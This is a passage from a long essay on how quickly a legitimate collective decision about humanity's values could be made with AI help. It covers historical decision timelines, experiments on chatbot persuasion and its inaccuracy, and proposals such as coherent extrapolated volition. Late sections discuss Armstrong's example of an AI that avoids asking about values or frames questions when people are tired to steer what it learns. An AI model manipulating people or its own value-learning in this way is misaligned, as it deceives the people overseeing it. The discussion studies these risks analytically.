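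The fourth step is too strong, because people can study a proposal and object to it in the same months, and a reversible decision can be revised after it takes effect. Suppose people have six months to read a proposal and object, and a vote takes another two. A reversible decision could then take effect after eight months. An irreversible decision would need the chance for revision beforehand, perhaps through a five-year trial, which would bring the total to almost six years. The minimum time is therefore longest for decisions that risk lock-in.

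### Six decisions and their dates

Records of past decisions give some idea of how long they take. The United Nations has published histories of two of its agreements, *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, with an introduction by Cançado Trindade, and *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*, with an introduction by Treves. In *Ratification of Amendments to the U.S. Constitution*, Huckabee (1997) counted the days from the final vote in Congress to ratification by three-quarters of the states. The Irish dates come from the records of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2017), including its page on the *Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018* (2018).

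The last row covers the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

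| Decision | Start and end | Total | Drafting and analysis | Waiting, bargaining, voting and ratification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights | 21 June 1946 (mandate) to 10 December 1948 (vote) | 2.5 years | Outline, survey of thinkers, redrafts | 81 meetings of one committee on 168 proposals for amendments |
| Law of the Sea Convention | 1 November 1967 (speech) to 16 November 1994 (in force) | 27 years | Studies, negotiating texts, six language versions | Nine-year conference, then 12 years until it took effect |
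| 26th Amendment, voting at 18 | 23 March to 1 July 1971 | 100 days | Almost none, as the text was final | Votes in state legislatures |
| 27th Amendment, pay of Congress | 25 September 1789 to 7 May 1992 | 74,003 days (over 202 years) | Almost none | Waiting for enough states |
| Repeal of Ireland's abortion ban | 29 July 2016 (assembly's chair appointed) to 18 September 2018 (signature) | Almost 26 months | Briefings, assembly's report, bill | Meetings, hearings, campaign, referendum, court cases |
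| High-risk duties in the EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 (proposal) to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 6.6 and 7.3 years | Draft law, guidance, technical standards | Negotiations, then time for companies to prepare |

These times were enough in each case, but a better-run process might have needed less. The table also leaves out failures. Members of Congress had introduced 10,980 proposals for constitutional amendments by September 1997. Congress sent 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27. The Equal Rights Amendment reached its deadline after just over ten years with approval from 35 of the necessary 38 states.

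The median also depends on how one counts. Huckabee gives a median of 670 days without the 27th Amendment, but this counts the Bill of Rights as ten amendments, which the states ratified together in 811 days. Counting those ten as one decision lowers the median to 342 days, so a successful American amendment usually takes about a year once Congress has approved it.

None of these decisions required everyone in the world to agree. The two international agreements depended on governments, and the quicker of them, the Universal Declaration, wasn't a binding treaty. Treaties that made its contents binding took effect only in 1976. On this record, a legitimate worldwide decision about values within weeks looks very unlikely. Agreeing on a short text in a few years looks possible, and nothing in the table suggests that the institutional steps would take thousands of years.

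### Where the time went in Ireland

The Irish case is the easiest to divide into stages because parliament recorded many of the dates. Voters added the Eighth Amendment to the constitution in 1983, giving the unborn a right to life equal to the mother's, and only another referendum could remove it. Parliament asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people to consider the question first.

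| Stage | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the assembly | 15 October 2016 | 78 |
| Assembly's meetings | 23 April 2017 | 190 |
| Writing its report | 29 June 2017 | 67 |
| Review by a parliamentary committee | 20 December 2017 | 174 |
| Preparing the bill | 7 March 2018 | 77 |
| Passage through parliament | 28 March 2018 | 21 |
| Referendum campaign | 25 May 2018 | 58 |
| Court challenges and signature | 18 September 2018 | 116 |

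If AI had written the report and the bill instantly, it would have saved 144 of the 781 days, or 18%. If it had also halved the time for setting up the assembly and for the committee's review, the process would still have taken about 17 months. Both estimates are generous to AI, because the 77 days before the bill included Christmas and political decisions about its content.

The assembly's members spent about 80 hours in session on the subject, or two ordinary working weeks. They could have met for a fortnight straight without any help from AI, but many people couldn't have left their jobs and families for that long. The gaps between weekends also gave the organizers time to look for experts who could impartially answer members' requests for information. The assembly heard from 25 professionals, 17 groups on both sides, and six women whom the ban had affected. The chair, Mary Laffoy, had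 hoped to finish in four weekends but added a fifth because the law was complicated and she didn't want to rush the vote into half a day.

AI could have helped most with the public's more than 13,000 written submissions. Members received a random sample, and staff drew their attention to the personal stories. A language model could have grouped all the submissions by argument and identified any arguments missing from the sample. That would have made the consultation more thorough, but it wouldn't have brought the referendum forward by much.

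The 116 days after the referendum are a clear example of allowing time for objections. Irish Legal News' *Eighth Amendment officially scrapped as referendum bill signed into law* reports that the Supreme Court dismissed the last legal challenge in the same month as the president signed the bill. The Council of Europe's *Background, initiator and participants* gives the result as 66.4% to 33.6%, but even after such a clear vote, opponents had a right to have a court hear their case. Judges could perhaps have heard it sooner, but they had to wait for someone to bring it.

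### Bargaining over the sea

The Law of the Sea Convention took so long partly because it covered so many issues. About 160 states had to settle who controlled coastal waters, straits, fisheries and minerals on the deep seabed. They tried to decide by consensus, negotiating packages in which each government could accept clauses it disliked because it gained more from others. Treves calls this procedure "at the same time necessary and lengthy", since landlocked countries, island states, naval powers and mining countries all wanted different things.

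The delegates were in formal session for only about a fifth of that time. The working sessions listed by the United Nations add up to about 645 days, including weekends, out of almost nine years. Governments needed some of the gaps to consult at home and hold smaller meetings, but a conference that met continuously might have finished several years earlier, even with 1970s technology.

AI could have helped in the sessions too. The conference began its main work in 1974 without a basic draft, and the committee chairs did not start writing one until 1975. A language model could have prepared a draft for the opening day and kept the six language versions consistent. It might also have searched for package deals that suited every government, though governments have an incentive to hide how little they would accept.

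The slow pace may even have made agreement harder. Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, when most of the text already had general support, and his government rejected the rules on seabed mining. The convention passed in 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Negotiators later held 15 more meetings over four years and adopted an agreement that changed the mining rules to make the convention acceptable to industrialized countries. A faster conference might have finished before the American election, although a new president could still have refused to ratify the result.

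Technology can also change while a law is being negotiated, as happened with the AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months after the Commission proposed the law, and legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models. The later postponement took effect much faster, about eight months after the Commission proposed it. One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. AI could speed up the drafting of standards, but firms and governments would still argue about how strict to make them.

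### Savings in consultations and lawmaking

Governments have begun to use AI for the paperwork involved in making decisions. In May 2025 the British government announced results from Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations into themes. When the Scottish government tried it on more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures, the tool found nearly the same themes as officials. The British government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of analysis a year across about 500 consultations.

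That averages 150 days of staff time per consultation. A team of ten would finish that work in three weeks, so the tool could shorten a consultation by about three weeks at most. The public would still need time to hear about the consultation and reply. The saving is worthwhile, and it would be larger for a consultation with millions of responses, where officials now have to rely on samples or hire many more people.

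The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan to use AI to help write and amend laws. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the government, which is sponsoring the project, forecast that lawmaking would become 70% faster. The country's rulers don't need the consent of an elected parliament, so drafting and analysis probably make up more of the process there than in Ireland.

Online consultation can shorten the stage in which people state their views. In 2015, Taiwan's government and volunteer programmers used a process called vTaiwan to invite the public to discuss how to regulate Uber. Participants voted on one another's short statements, and software showed which ones had support among people who otherwise disagreed. The consultation took about four weeks, but new rules for services like Uber came only in 2016. The AI-mediated discussions in Tessler and colleagues' experiments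 were even quicker, but like the vTaiwan consultation, they weren't binding.

### Delay without deliberation

Some of the calendar time in these records did nothing for legitimacy. Hardly anyone thought about the 27th Amendment for most of the 202 years it took to ratify, until a student, Gregory Watson, started a campaign for it in the 1980s. The Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum* credits the assembly with helping to break years of political deadlock. Irish politicians had avoided the subject because it was divisive, and women who needed abortions suffered as a result. A deadline or a few braver politicians could have removed such delays, but faster thinking wouldn't have.

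Other delays have a purpose. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer discusses the philosopher Joseph Heath's proposal for "slow institutions", which would counteract the mistakes of quick intuition. Good policies can be hard to explain, while a bad one may appeal to people immediately, so a waiting period gives people time to understand the better argument. Sauer also describes the separation of powers and other checks as ways for a society to protect itself from its own irrational moments.

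AI might shorten the wait for a good explanation by tailoring one to what each person already knows, but it can't shorten a wait meant to show whether an opinion lasts. For example, if a constitution requires two votes a year apart, the delay is there to see whether people still want the change after their anger or enthusiasm has faded.

The states ratified the 26th Amendment quickly because people had already argued about lowering the voting age for almost thirty years and the states suddenly had a practical reason to finish. Jennings Randolph, a member of Congress, first proposed the change in 1942. In December 1970 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could lower the voting age only for federal elections, which meant that many states would have to keep two lists of voters. Ratification then took 100 days, according to the National Archives' *Amending the Constitution*, and was finished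 in time for the 1972 election. Americans have not seriously disputed the amendment since. If AI could shorten those thirty years of argument, it would save far more time than it could by speeding up ratification.

A decision may also gain much of its legitimacy after it is made. Cançado Trindade writes that the Universal Declaration acquired an authority its drafters couldn't have foreseen, mainly because later generations in different cultures recognized their own hopes in it. It inspired more than seventy treaties. On this view, a fast and imperfect decision could take effect now and gain acceptance over time, which would weaken the first premise of the argument for a minimum time.

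Governments' later support for the Universal Declaration was good evidence for it partly because they could ignore it or interpret it differently. If a powerful AI enforced a set of values from the start, people couldn't refuse them, and might come to support them because they had never seen anything else or because the AI had influenced them. Their support would then not be good evidence for those values.

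Finally, people can decide faster by delegating authority in advance. Once a legislature has given a central bank the power to set interest rates, the bank can change them in a single meeting. This works because the bank's task is narrow, the legislature can change its mandate, and the bank can reverse a bad decision at a later meeting. A mandate to settle humanity's values permanently would have none of these features.

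### Trust in quick moral decisions

Even when a fast decision would be legitimate, people may not trust it. Yang's *Reverence over Rapidness* reports twelve experiments with 6,971 participants, who thought more highly of an AI when it took longer over a moral trade-off than over a non-moral choice with the same structure. The moral cases included decisions about how to share resources and the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by letting it kill another. The preference for slower moral decisions persisted even when slowness led to worse outcomes. Yang attributes it mainly to people overextending their ideas of how a good moral decision-maker behaves.

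Deciding quickly can also improve someone's reputation. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) told 119 people about two men who had each found a wallet full of cash. One man decided quickly what to do, and the other deliberated for a long time first. Participants thought the quick man had the better character when both men handed in the wallet, and the worse character when both kept the money.

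In a second experiment, 553 students judged a poor mother called Pamela. Her wealthy employer, whose interest in her son made her suspicious, offered to triple her salary if he could adopt the boy. Students condemned her more for agreeing after three seconds than after three days. They thought slightly better of her for refusing quickly, though that difference could easily have been chance. Critcher and colleagues concluded that people see a fast choice as a sign that the person was certain, and so had no conflicting motives.

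The two sets of results are compatible if people think badly of slow decisions when the right answer is obvious and of quick ones when every option gives up something important. Decisions about humanity's values will seem obvious to some people and difficult to others, so a quick verdict might please those who already agreed with it and convince everyone else that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

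Work outside ethics mostly favours slowness. *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people considered slow, deliberate thinkers more reliable than intuitive ones, even when both were accurate. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn't Always Better* reports that a brief delay makes a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful and useful.

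A designer could exploit these findings by making an AI wait before it announces a conclusion it has already reached. People would probably trust the conclusion more, but they would have no better reason to accept it. These experiments therefore measure trust rather than legitimacy. They also compare seconds with days at most, and their participants judge individuals or machines, so the results don't show whether a parliament should take two months or two years.

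### Whether a computed answer needs ratifying

An AI could extrapolate humanity's values in an afternoon, but the result would not bind anybody. The minimum time for a legitimate collective decision becomes relevant when someone proposes to act on that result.

A supporter of one-shot extrapolation might reply that the result doesn't need a referendum, because the computation has already taken everyone's objections into account. If the AI has worked out what each person would say after years of reflection, holding a vote before they have reflected seems to favor their less considered views.

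Ireland offers a rough comparison. In April 2017, 64% of the assembly's members recommended that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Thirteen months later, 66.4% of voters chose to remove the ban. The questions were different, so the figures are close partly by luck. But even if the assembly had been known to predict referendums perfectly, few people would have agreed to cancel the vote. Laffoy told parliament that the assembly only made recommendations and should not usurp the role of elected members, and that the people were the ultimate decision-makers under the constitution.

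The referendum gave the losing side an equal say, a count they could check, and the right to campaign for another vote. An extrapolation would give them only a claim that wiser versions of themselves agree with the other side, and they can't question those versions. Yudkowsky's Last Judge wouldn't help much, because a single judge with a veto isn't accountable to them and gives them no chance to object. So a computed answer that binds everyone needs ratification at least as much as one people reach by arguing.

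Computing humanity's idealized values might not require a collective decision at the end if people ratify the procedure while engineers are still building the machine. This is the approach's best chance of avoiding the delay such a decision would add. But coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) revises its own method, so people would be approving a procedure whose final form nobody had seen.

A narrower mandate would be easier to defend. Legislatures could authorize the AI for five years at a time to prevent engineered plagues and a short list of similar disasters, and require a new decision before it did anything permanent. Within those limits it could act in seconds. The AI would also have to stop if the legislatures let the mandate lapse, and ensuring that it did would be a technical problem as well as a legal one.

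AI-accelerated deliberation needs the same formal decision as one-shot extrapolation, but people hear proposals and object to them while they deliberate, so much of the minimum time for a legitimate decision overlaps with the deliberation itself. One-shot extrapolation can overlap with public debate only if its makers announce their plans early. A team that built its machine in secret would have to start the process of notice, objection and decision after it had the answer.

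## AI persuasion when deliberation is compressed

A vote is less legitimate if an AI has talked voters into their opinions. In AI-accelerated deliberation, people would hear many arguments from machines in a short time, and experiments since 2024 show that chatbots are already very good at changing minds. How worrying this is depends partly on how chatbots persuade people.

### Reasons, persuasion and manipulation

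A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking could try to change his mind in three ways. She could convince him by reasons, explaining the risks, answering his questions and leaving him to judge whether he should stop. She could persuade him by whatever works, trying statistics, then a frightening photograph, then a story about another patient, and then repeating whichever makes him cut down. This may include good reasons, but she uses them only because they are effective. Or she could manipulate him by waiting until he is exhausted and grieving for a friend, and then telling him that one more cigarette might kill him. Manipulation changes someone's mind by getting round their judgment or exploiting its weaknesses.

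Two rough tests help tell these apart: whether the method would work less well for a false conclusion, and whether it would still work if the person knew exactly what the persuader was doing. The doctor's explanation passes both tests, and her lie fails both.

A harder case is an AI adviser that says only true things but chooses which ones people hear. Suppose twenty considerations bear on a moral proposal, ten on each side. Each one in favour should double the odds that the proposal is right, and each one against should halve them, so someone who starts at 50% and hears all twenty should stay there. If the AI mentions only eight in favour and two against, and the listener takes these for a fair sample, the listener's odds become 2⁸/2², or 64 to 1, which is over 98% confidence.

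Lawyers also present only the considerations that help their case, but few people call this manipulation, because jurors know that the lawyer is on one side and that another lawyer will speak next. The AI's selection is manipulative if it lets the listener mistake it for a balanced account. It then fails the first test, because the AI could have produced the same confidence in the opposite conclusion, and the second, because a listener who knew that considerations were missing would ask for them.

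Order is more difficult, because an adviser has to start somewhere. Lang doubts that even a "Socratic" AI, which mainly asks questions, could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it asks. A good teacher picks the order that makes a subject easiest to understand. An AI could pick the order it predicts will produce the most agreement, and these would sometimes be the same order. A transcript therefore can't always show whether an AI has crossed the line. An inspector would also need to know what the AI was trying to achieve when it chose the order.

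### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Researchers have already built chatbots that select replies by their predicted persuasive effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a fixed position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. In some conversations, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model, trained for this task, predicted would move the person's opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of freely available models, and made a small model at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o.

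The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the models to use deep canvassing, the conversational method used in the doorstep experiments in Miami, made them less persuasive than the plain instruction did. This may be because the method involves exchanging personal stories, and a model has none of its own.

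Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped surprisingly little, adding about 0.4 points on average. A smaller experiment had seemed to show a larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) recruited 900 people for short debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given personal data such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. They also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. But in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that they had made a calculation error and that this difference wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personal data made GPT-4 more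 persuasive.

Packing in facts made the models less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, with almost 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making as many claims as possible rather than the source of the persuasion, because telling one model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion.

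Experiments on voters found similar but smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by two or three points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was over ten points. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump. If that explains the difference, AI will be most persuasive on new questions, and a reflection on humanity's future would raise many of them.

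### Debate champions and canvassers

These chatbots were not tested against skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue about, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Debaters and models then tried to persuade members of the British public in text conversations, and the participants didn't know whether a person or an AI was writing. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

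Of these debaters, 43 came back for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been chance. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead, and it also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and one with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

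The AI's persuasive advantage over the experts seems to come from its ability to produce arguments quickly, which is also what supporters of AI-accelerated deliberation want from it. It wrote 294-word replies in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than the coached group, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

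People were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. These are correlations, but they suggest that fact-filled persuasion does poorly on the first test, since it seems to work about as well with false claims as with true ones.

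### Correcting false beliefs

The same ability can do a lot of good. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested it on conspiracy theories in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, 2,190 believers described a theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo answered that evidence. Their belief fell by 20% on average, though many psychologists had thought people held such beliefs for emotional reasons that evidence couldn't change. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false. In *Data from*, the study's archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand report that belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell.

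Later work supports the basic result, with a smaller effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 955 people that belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12%, and belief in other claims that experts reject fell by about 6%. The effect did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an expert, so the facts probably mattered more than who delivered them. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories about events still in progress.

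This is good evidence for AI-accelerated deliberation, since people changed their minds when somebody answered their actual reasons. But AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, conclude that people aren't inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. Debunking did produce more of the very large changes in belief, though, and later corrections reversed the harm done by promoting conspiracies. Instructing the AI to give only accurate information also made it far less effective at promoting them.

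That instruction works well for conspiracy theories because there are few true things to say in favour of most of them. But a disputed moral question has plenty of true considerations on each side, so an AI could follow the instruction perfectly and still persuade people of either answer.

### How long the changes last

| Experiment | Subject | Last follow-up | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conspiracy theories | 2 months | The reduction in belief persisted |
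| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | British political issues | 1 month | 36 to 42% of the effect |
| Lin and colleagues, in Vargiu and Nai | Election candidates | 1 month | About a third of the effect |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | British political issues | 5 to 10 months | 1.9 points, down from 12.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Gifts to charity | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect |
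| Salvi and colleagues, 2025 | Debate topics | None | Unknown |
| Boissin and colleagues, 2025 | Conspiracy theories and other rejected beliefs | None | Unknown |

How long persuasion lasts is a poor guide to whether it relied on manipulation or good reasons, because people forget good arguments and a convert to a cult may stay for decades. In the 2026 study, the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4, and the AI's effect didn't fade faster.

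These experiments tested persuasion on policies, candidates, factual beliefs and a donation of at most £1, and none measured changes in people's deepest moral values over several years. Someone can change their mind about a tax without caring any more or less about equality. The conversations were short, with a median of 14 minutes in the experiments with debaters, whereas AI-accelerated deliberation might involve thousands of conversations with the same adviser. The effects of those conversations could add up, or people could grow wary of an adviser that was always trying to persuade them. The participants were mostly paid volunteers, and many people wouldn't choose to spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a machine.

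### Why hurrying raises the risk

A short deliberation leaves less time for rebuttal. If checking a claim takes five minutes, checking the 37 that an AI makes in one conversation takes about three hours, and few people would do that themselves. In a slow public debate, journalists and opponents check some of the claims for them, and the replies reach the audience over the following months. Fast decisions also happen while the effect of persuasion is still near its full strength. A vote held just after a campaign of AI conversations would reflect most of the 12.9-point effect in the 2026 study, but only about 15% of that effect would remain ten months later.

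People would also have no time to see how an idea works in practice. Many Western intellectuals who found Soviet communism convincing in the 1930s abandoned it after seeing what communist governments did, some only when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956. People who reflected for three years would have to judge a comparable theory almost entirely on how convincing it sounded.

Relying on a few AI models adds the danger that many people will be misled in the same direction at once. Suppose each source of advice has a 10% chance of being slanted on a given question. If a million people ask different friends, about 100,000 of them get slanted advice, and much of it is slanted in different directions. If they all ask the same model, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets slanted advice and a 10% chance that everybody does, all in the same direction. Each person's risk is 10% either way, but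 if the shared model is slanted, nobody is left with a different view to point out the mistake.

Using several models helps only if their biases are independent. In the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models, so a voter who switched models might have encountered the same problem. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks moral progress depends on ideas spreading through many people with different blind spots, and worries that a few AIs that give everyone similar answers could come to dominate this process.

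The companies that make the models would also gain a lot of influence. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best AI, the developer could still decide which positions it would argue for. Personal advisers that start from each user's values, as Lang recommends, would make the advice more varied. But if they all ran on the same model, its way of interpreting values would still affect everyone's advice.

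### Safeguards and the time they take

The obvious safeguard is to give people opposed AI advisers, like the lawyers in a trial. The second adviser could expose false claims and supply missing considerations, and later corrections have worked against conspiracy theories, which is encouraging. Hearing a second side for 14 minutes on each of a hundred questions would take about 23 hours, or more than five months for someone with one free hour a week. The advisers would need equal time, or the one that made more claims might win. They might also overlook the same considerations, and a perfectly matched pair could leave people where they started, protected from manipulation but with no better views.

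Slowing the AI down is easier. Making it reply at the debaters' pace added about ten minutes to a conversation and removed its advantage over the coached debaters, but the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debate champion. People also felt they learned less.

A cooling-off period delays a decision until some of the persuasion has faded. On the figures above, roughly 60% of the effect of a political conversation fades within one month, and about 85% within ten. Waiting helps little if the AI keeps campaigning in the meantime, and it also gives people time to forget sound arguments. Ten months would add little to a reflection lasting centuries, but is too long for one meant to last weeks. If ten decisions each depended on the one before, waiting ten months for each would take more than eight years.

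Retesting people's views a year later, without AI help, would mean that only irreversible decisions have to wait for the results. But if opinions stayed the same, that might only show that everyone had kept hearing the same advice.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI takes almost no time but may achieve little. Boissin and colleagues found that it made no significant difference. The full title of a later study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, adds "not because of but despite being perceived as AI", which suggests that people discount an AI somewhat but still change their minds. In Salvi and colleagues' debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, though this was only a correlation. Disclosing what the AI is trying to achieve, and whether anyone trained it to change opinions, would probably be more useful than disclosing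 only that it is an AI.

Another proposal in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* is to treat it as an alarm if almost everyone comes to hold values that people in 2026 would actively hate, since that might mean a harmful ideology had taken over. The commenter who suggests committing in advance to today's values admits that past civilizations, by the same rule, might have locked in the obedience of wives to their husbands. The rule would be a reasonable trigger for pausing to look for manipulation, even though it would be a terrible way to choose which values to keep. Each false alarm would delay deliberation for as long as the investigation took.

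For a decision that can't be undone, I would want at least advisers who argue opposing sides and a retest after a year. Reflection with those safeguards could still be finished in a few years, but not in a few weeks.

### Choosing arguments inside an extrapolation

Similar problems arise in one-shot extrapolation, even though it doesn't persuade any living person. To compute what people would think if they knew more, the program has to specify what the modelled people learn, from whom and in what order. If Fred would become a libertarian after hearing one set of true arguments and a socialist after hearing another, the program needs a rule for choosing between them. Somebody must also decide whether a modelled orator may sway a modelled crowd. Allowing only formal argument would leave out much of how people normally learn from one another, but with no restrictions the model would include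 flattery and hypnosis.

An AI could also have a motive to choose badly. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows how this can happen when an AI learns its values by asking people questions. In its deliberately silly example, an AI can either bake one cake or kill three people. It thinks there is a 50% chance that cakes are what matter and a 50% chance that deaths are. It can ask which is right, but it already knows the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1. It doesn't ask, because if it stays undecided it will kill three people, which it expects to be worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

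An AI that expected a more convenient answer would have an incentive to ask people. It might ask when they were tired, use ambiguous words or choose a leading example. Armstrong mentions the trolley problem, where people often react differently to pulling a lever and to pushing someone in front of the trolley, though the two cases are formally similar. An AI could present whichever version would lead it to learn the more convenient general rule.

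He proposes a condition called conservation of expected ethics. Let P(C(u)) be the probability the AI gives to u being the correct set of values. For every action a that it could take,

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

This means the AI shouldn't expect any of its actions to shift that probability on average. It can still learn by asking, which may move the probability from 50% to 0% or 100%, provided it thought both answers equally likely beforehand. In the example, the AI knew the answer would be "cake", so it should already have valued cake.

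This condition isn't quite enough. Suppose the AI can make three of either cake or death, or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier to make, and expects to be told that the harder one is moral. The condition holds because cake and death are symmetrical, but the AI would still rather not ask, because the answer would lead it to make one of something instead of three. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, including which option is easier.

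A similar rule for extrapolation would stop the AI from steering the result by picking Fred's reading list. But if the order of reading changes what Fred ends up valuing, as path dependence implies, the designers still have to choose an order, pick one at random, or try many and keep only the conclusions Fred reaches under every order tried. The choice is especially delicate for coherent extrapolated volition, which acts where people's wishes agree. If the designers rewarded the AI for finding agreement, the AI could create agreement by choosing arguments that brought the modelled people together.

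Computing idealized values has one clear advantage here over speeding up human deliberation. The program could give every modelled person advisers on opposing sides and a ten-month cooling-off period, which would take about three days at a hundred times human speed. It could also run the same debate in a thousand different orders, which nobody can do with living people.

The disadvantage is that far fewer people could detect a slant in an extrapolation. When a chatbot slants its advice to the public, or the Habermas Machine slants its statements, users can compare answers, journalists can test the system and rivals can complain. In an extrapolation, the slant might lie in a few lines of code or in a trained model that nobody fully understands. A thousand modelled people who each had one serious conversation a day for fifty years would produce about 18 million transcripts, and even accurate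 transcripts might not reveal why the AI had chosen those arguments. Before the run, the designers could publish their rules for choosing arguments and let outsiders look for small cases where they fail. That would take months or years, though it could overlap with building the machine.

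## Whether a predicted or delegated reflection can replace a real one

Comparing the speed of one-shot extrapolation with that of fifty years of real thought makes sense only if both would produce the same values. The results could differ even if the AI made no mistakes, because reflection may not lead to a single set of values. People may also need to go through the reflection themselves for the result to count as theirs.

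### The order in which people learn things

Path dependence means that the result of reflection depends on the order in which a person encounters facts, arguments and experiences. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* gives the example of someone who plans to settle ethics by first learning a lot of facts. This person could start with world history, Western philosophy, Eastern philosophy or LessWrong, and whatever they learn first will affect how they understand the rest. The commenter doubts that even someone with a perfect memory would consider every idea fairly.

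Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some process of idealization, such as learning all the relevant facts. Carlsmith points out that people's values are often accidental. In his example, someone meets an admirer of the Stoics, follows her to Delaware for her medical training, and ends up reading Seneca and spending time with libertarians. An idealized reflection might involve many similar accidents.

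Whether more time would cancel these accidents out depends on how strongly early influences affect later ones. In a simple model called Pólya's urn, extra time makes each person's view more stable without bringing different people's views together. Suppose a reader starts with one book from each of two moral traditions, and the chance that the next book comes from a tradition equals that tradition's share of the books read so far. After a thousand books the shares hardly move, so the reader seems to have reached a settled view. But every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. One reader in five ends up with more than 90% of their books from a single tradition, and the shares of two readers who started out identical differ by 33 percentage points on average.

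Real people can notice that their reading is one-sided and correct it, and some arguments are simply better than others. How much reading order matters is therefore an empirical question, and fast simulations could help answer it if the models of people were accurate. Ten books can be read in 3.6 million orders, but researchers would need to simulate only a random sample. If 1,000 random orders all led to the same conclusion, researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all orders led to a different one.

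Some conclusions would probably pass this test. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would devote themselves to maximizing helium or eating bricks. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* thinks a good reflection should reject slavery and avoid cults, though it may not matter exactly how libertarian the result is.

CEV has some protection against path dependence because it acts only on what most extrapolated people would "predictably" want, as Arbital puts it. If the AI treats the order in which people learn things as unknown, conclusions that depend on that order will be hard to predict, and it will leave those questions open. But if the designers build in one order, the same conclusions will seem predictable even though they are just as arbitrary.

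### Letting possible reflections judge one another

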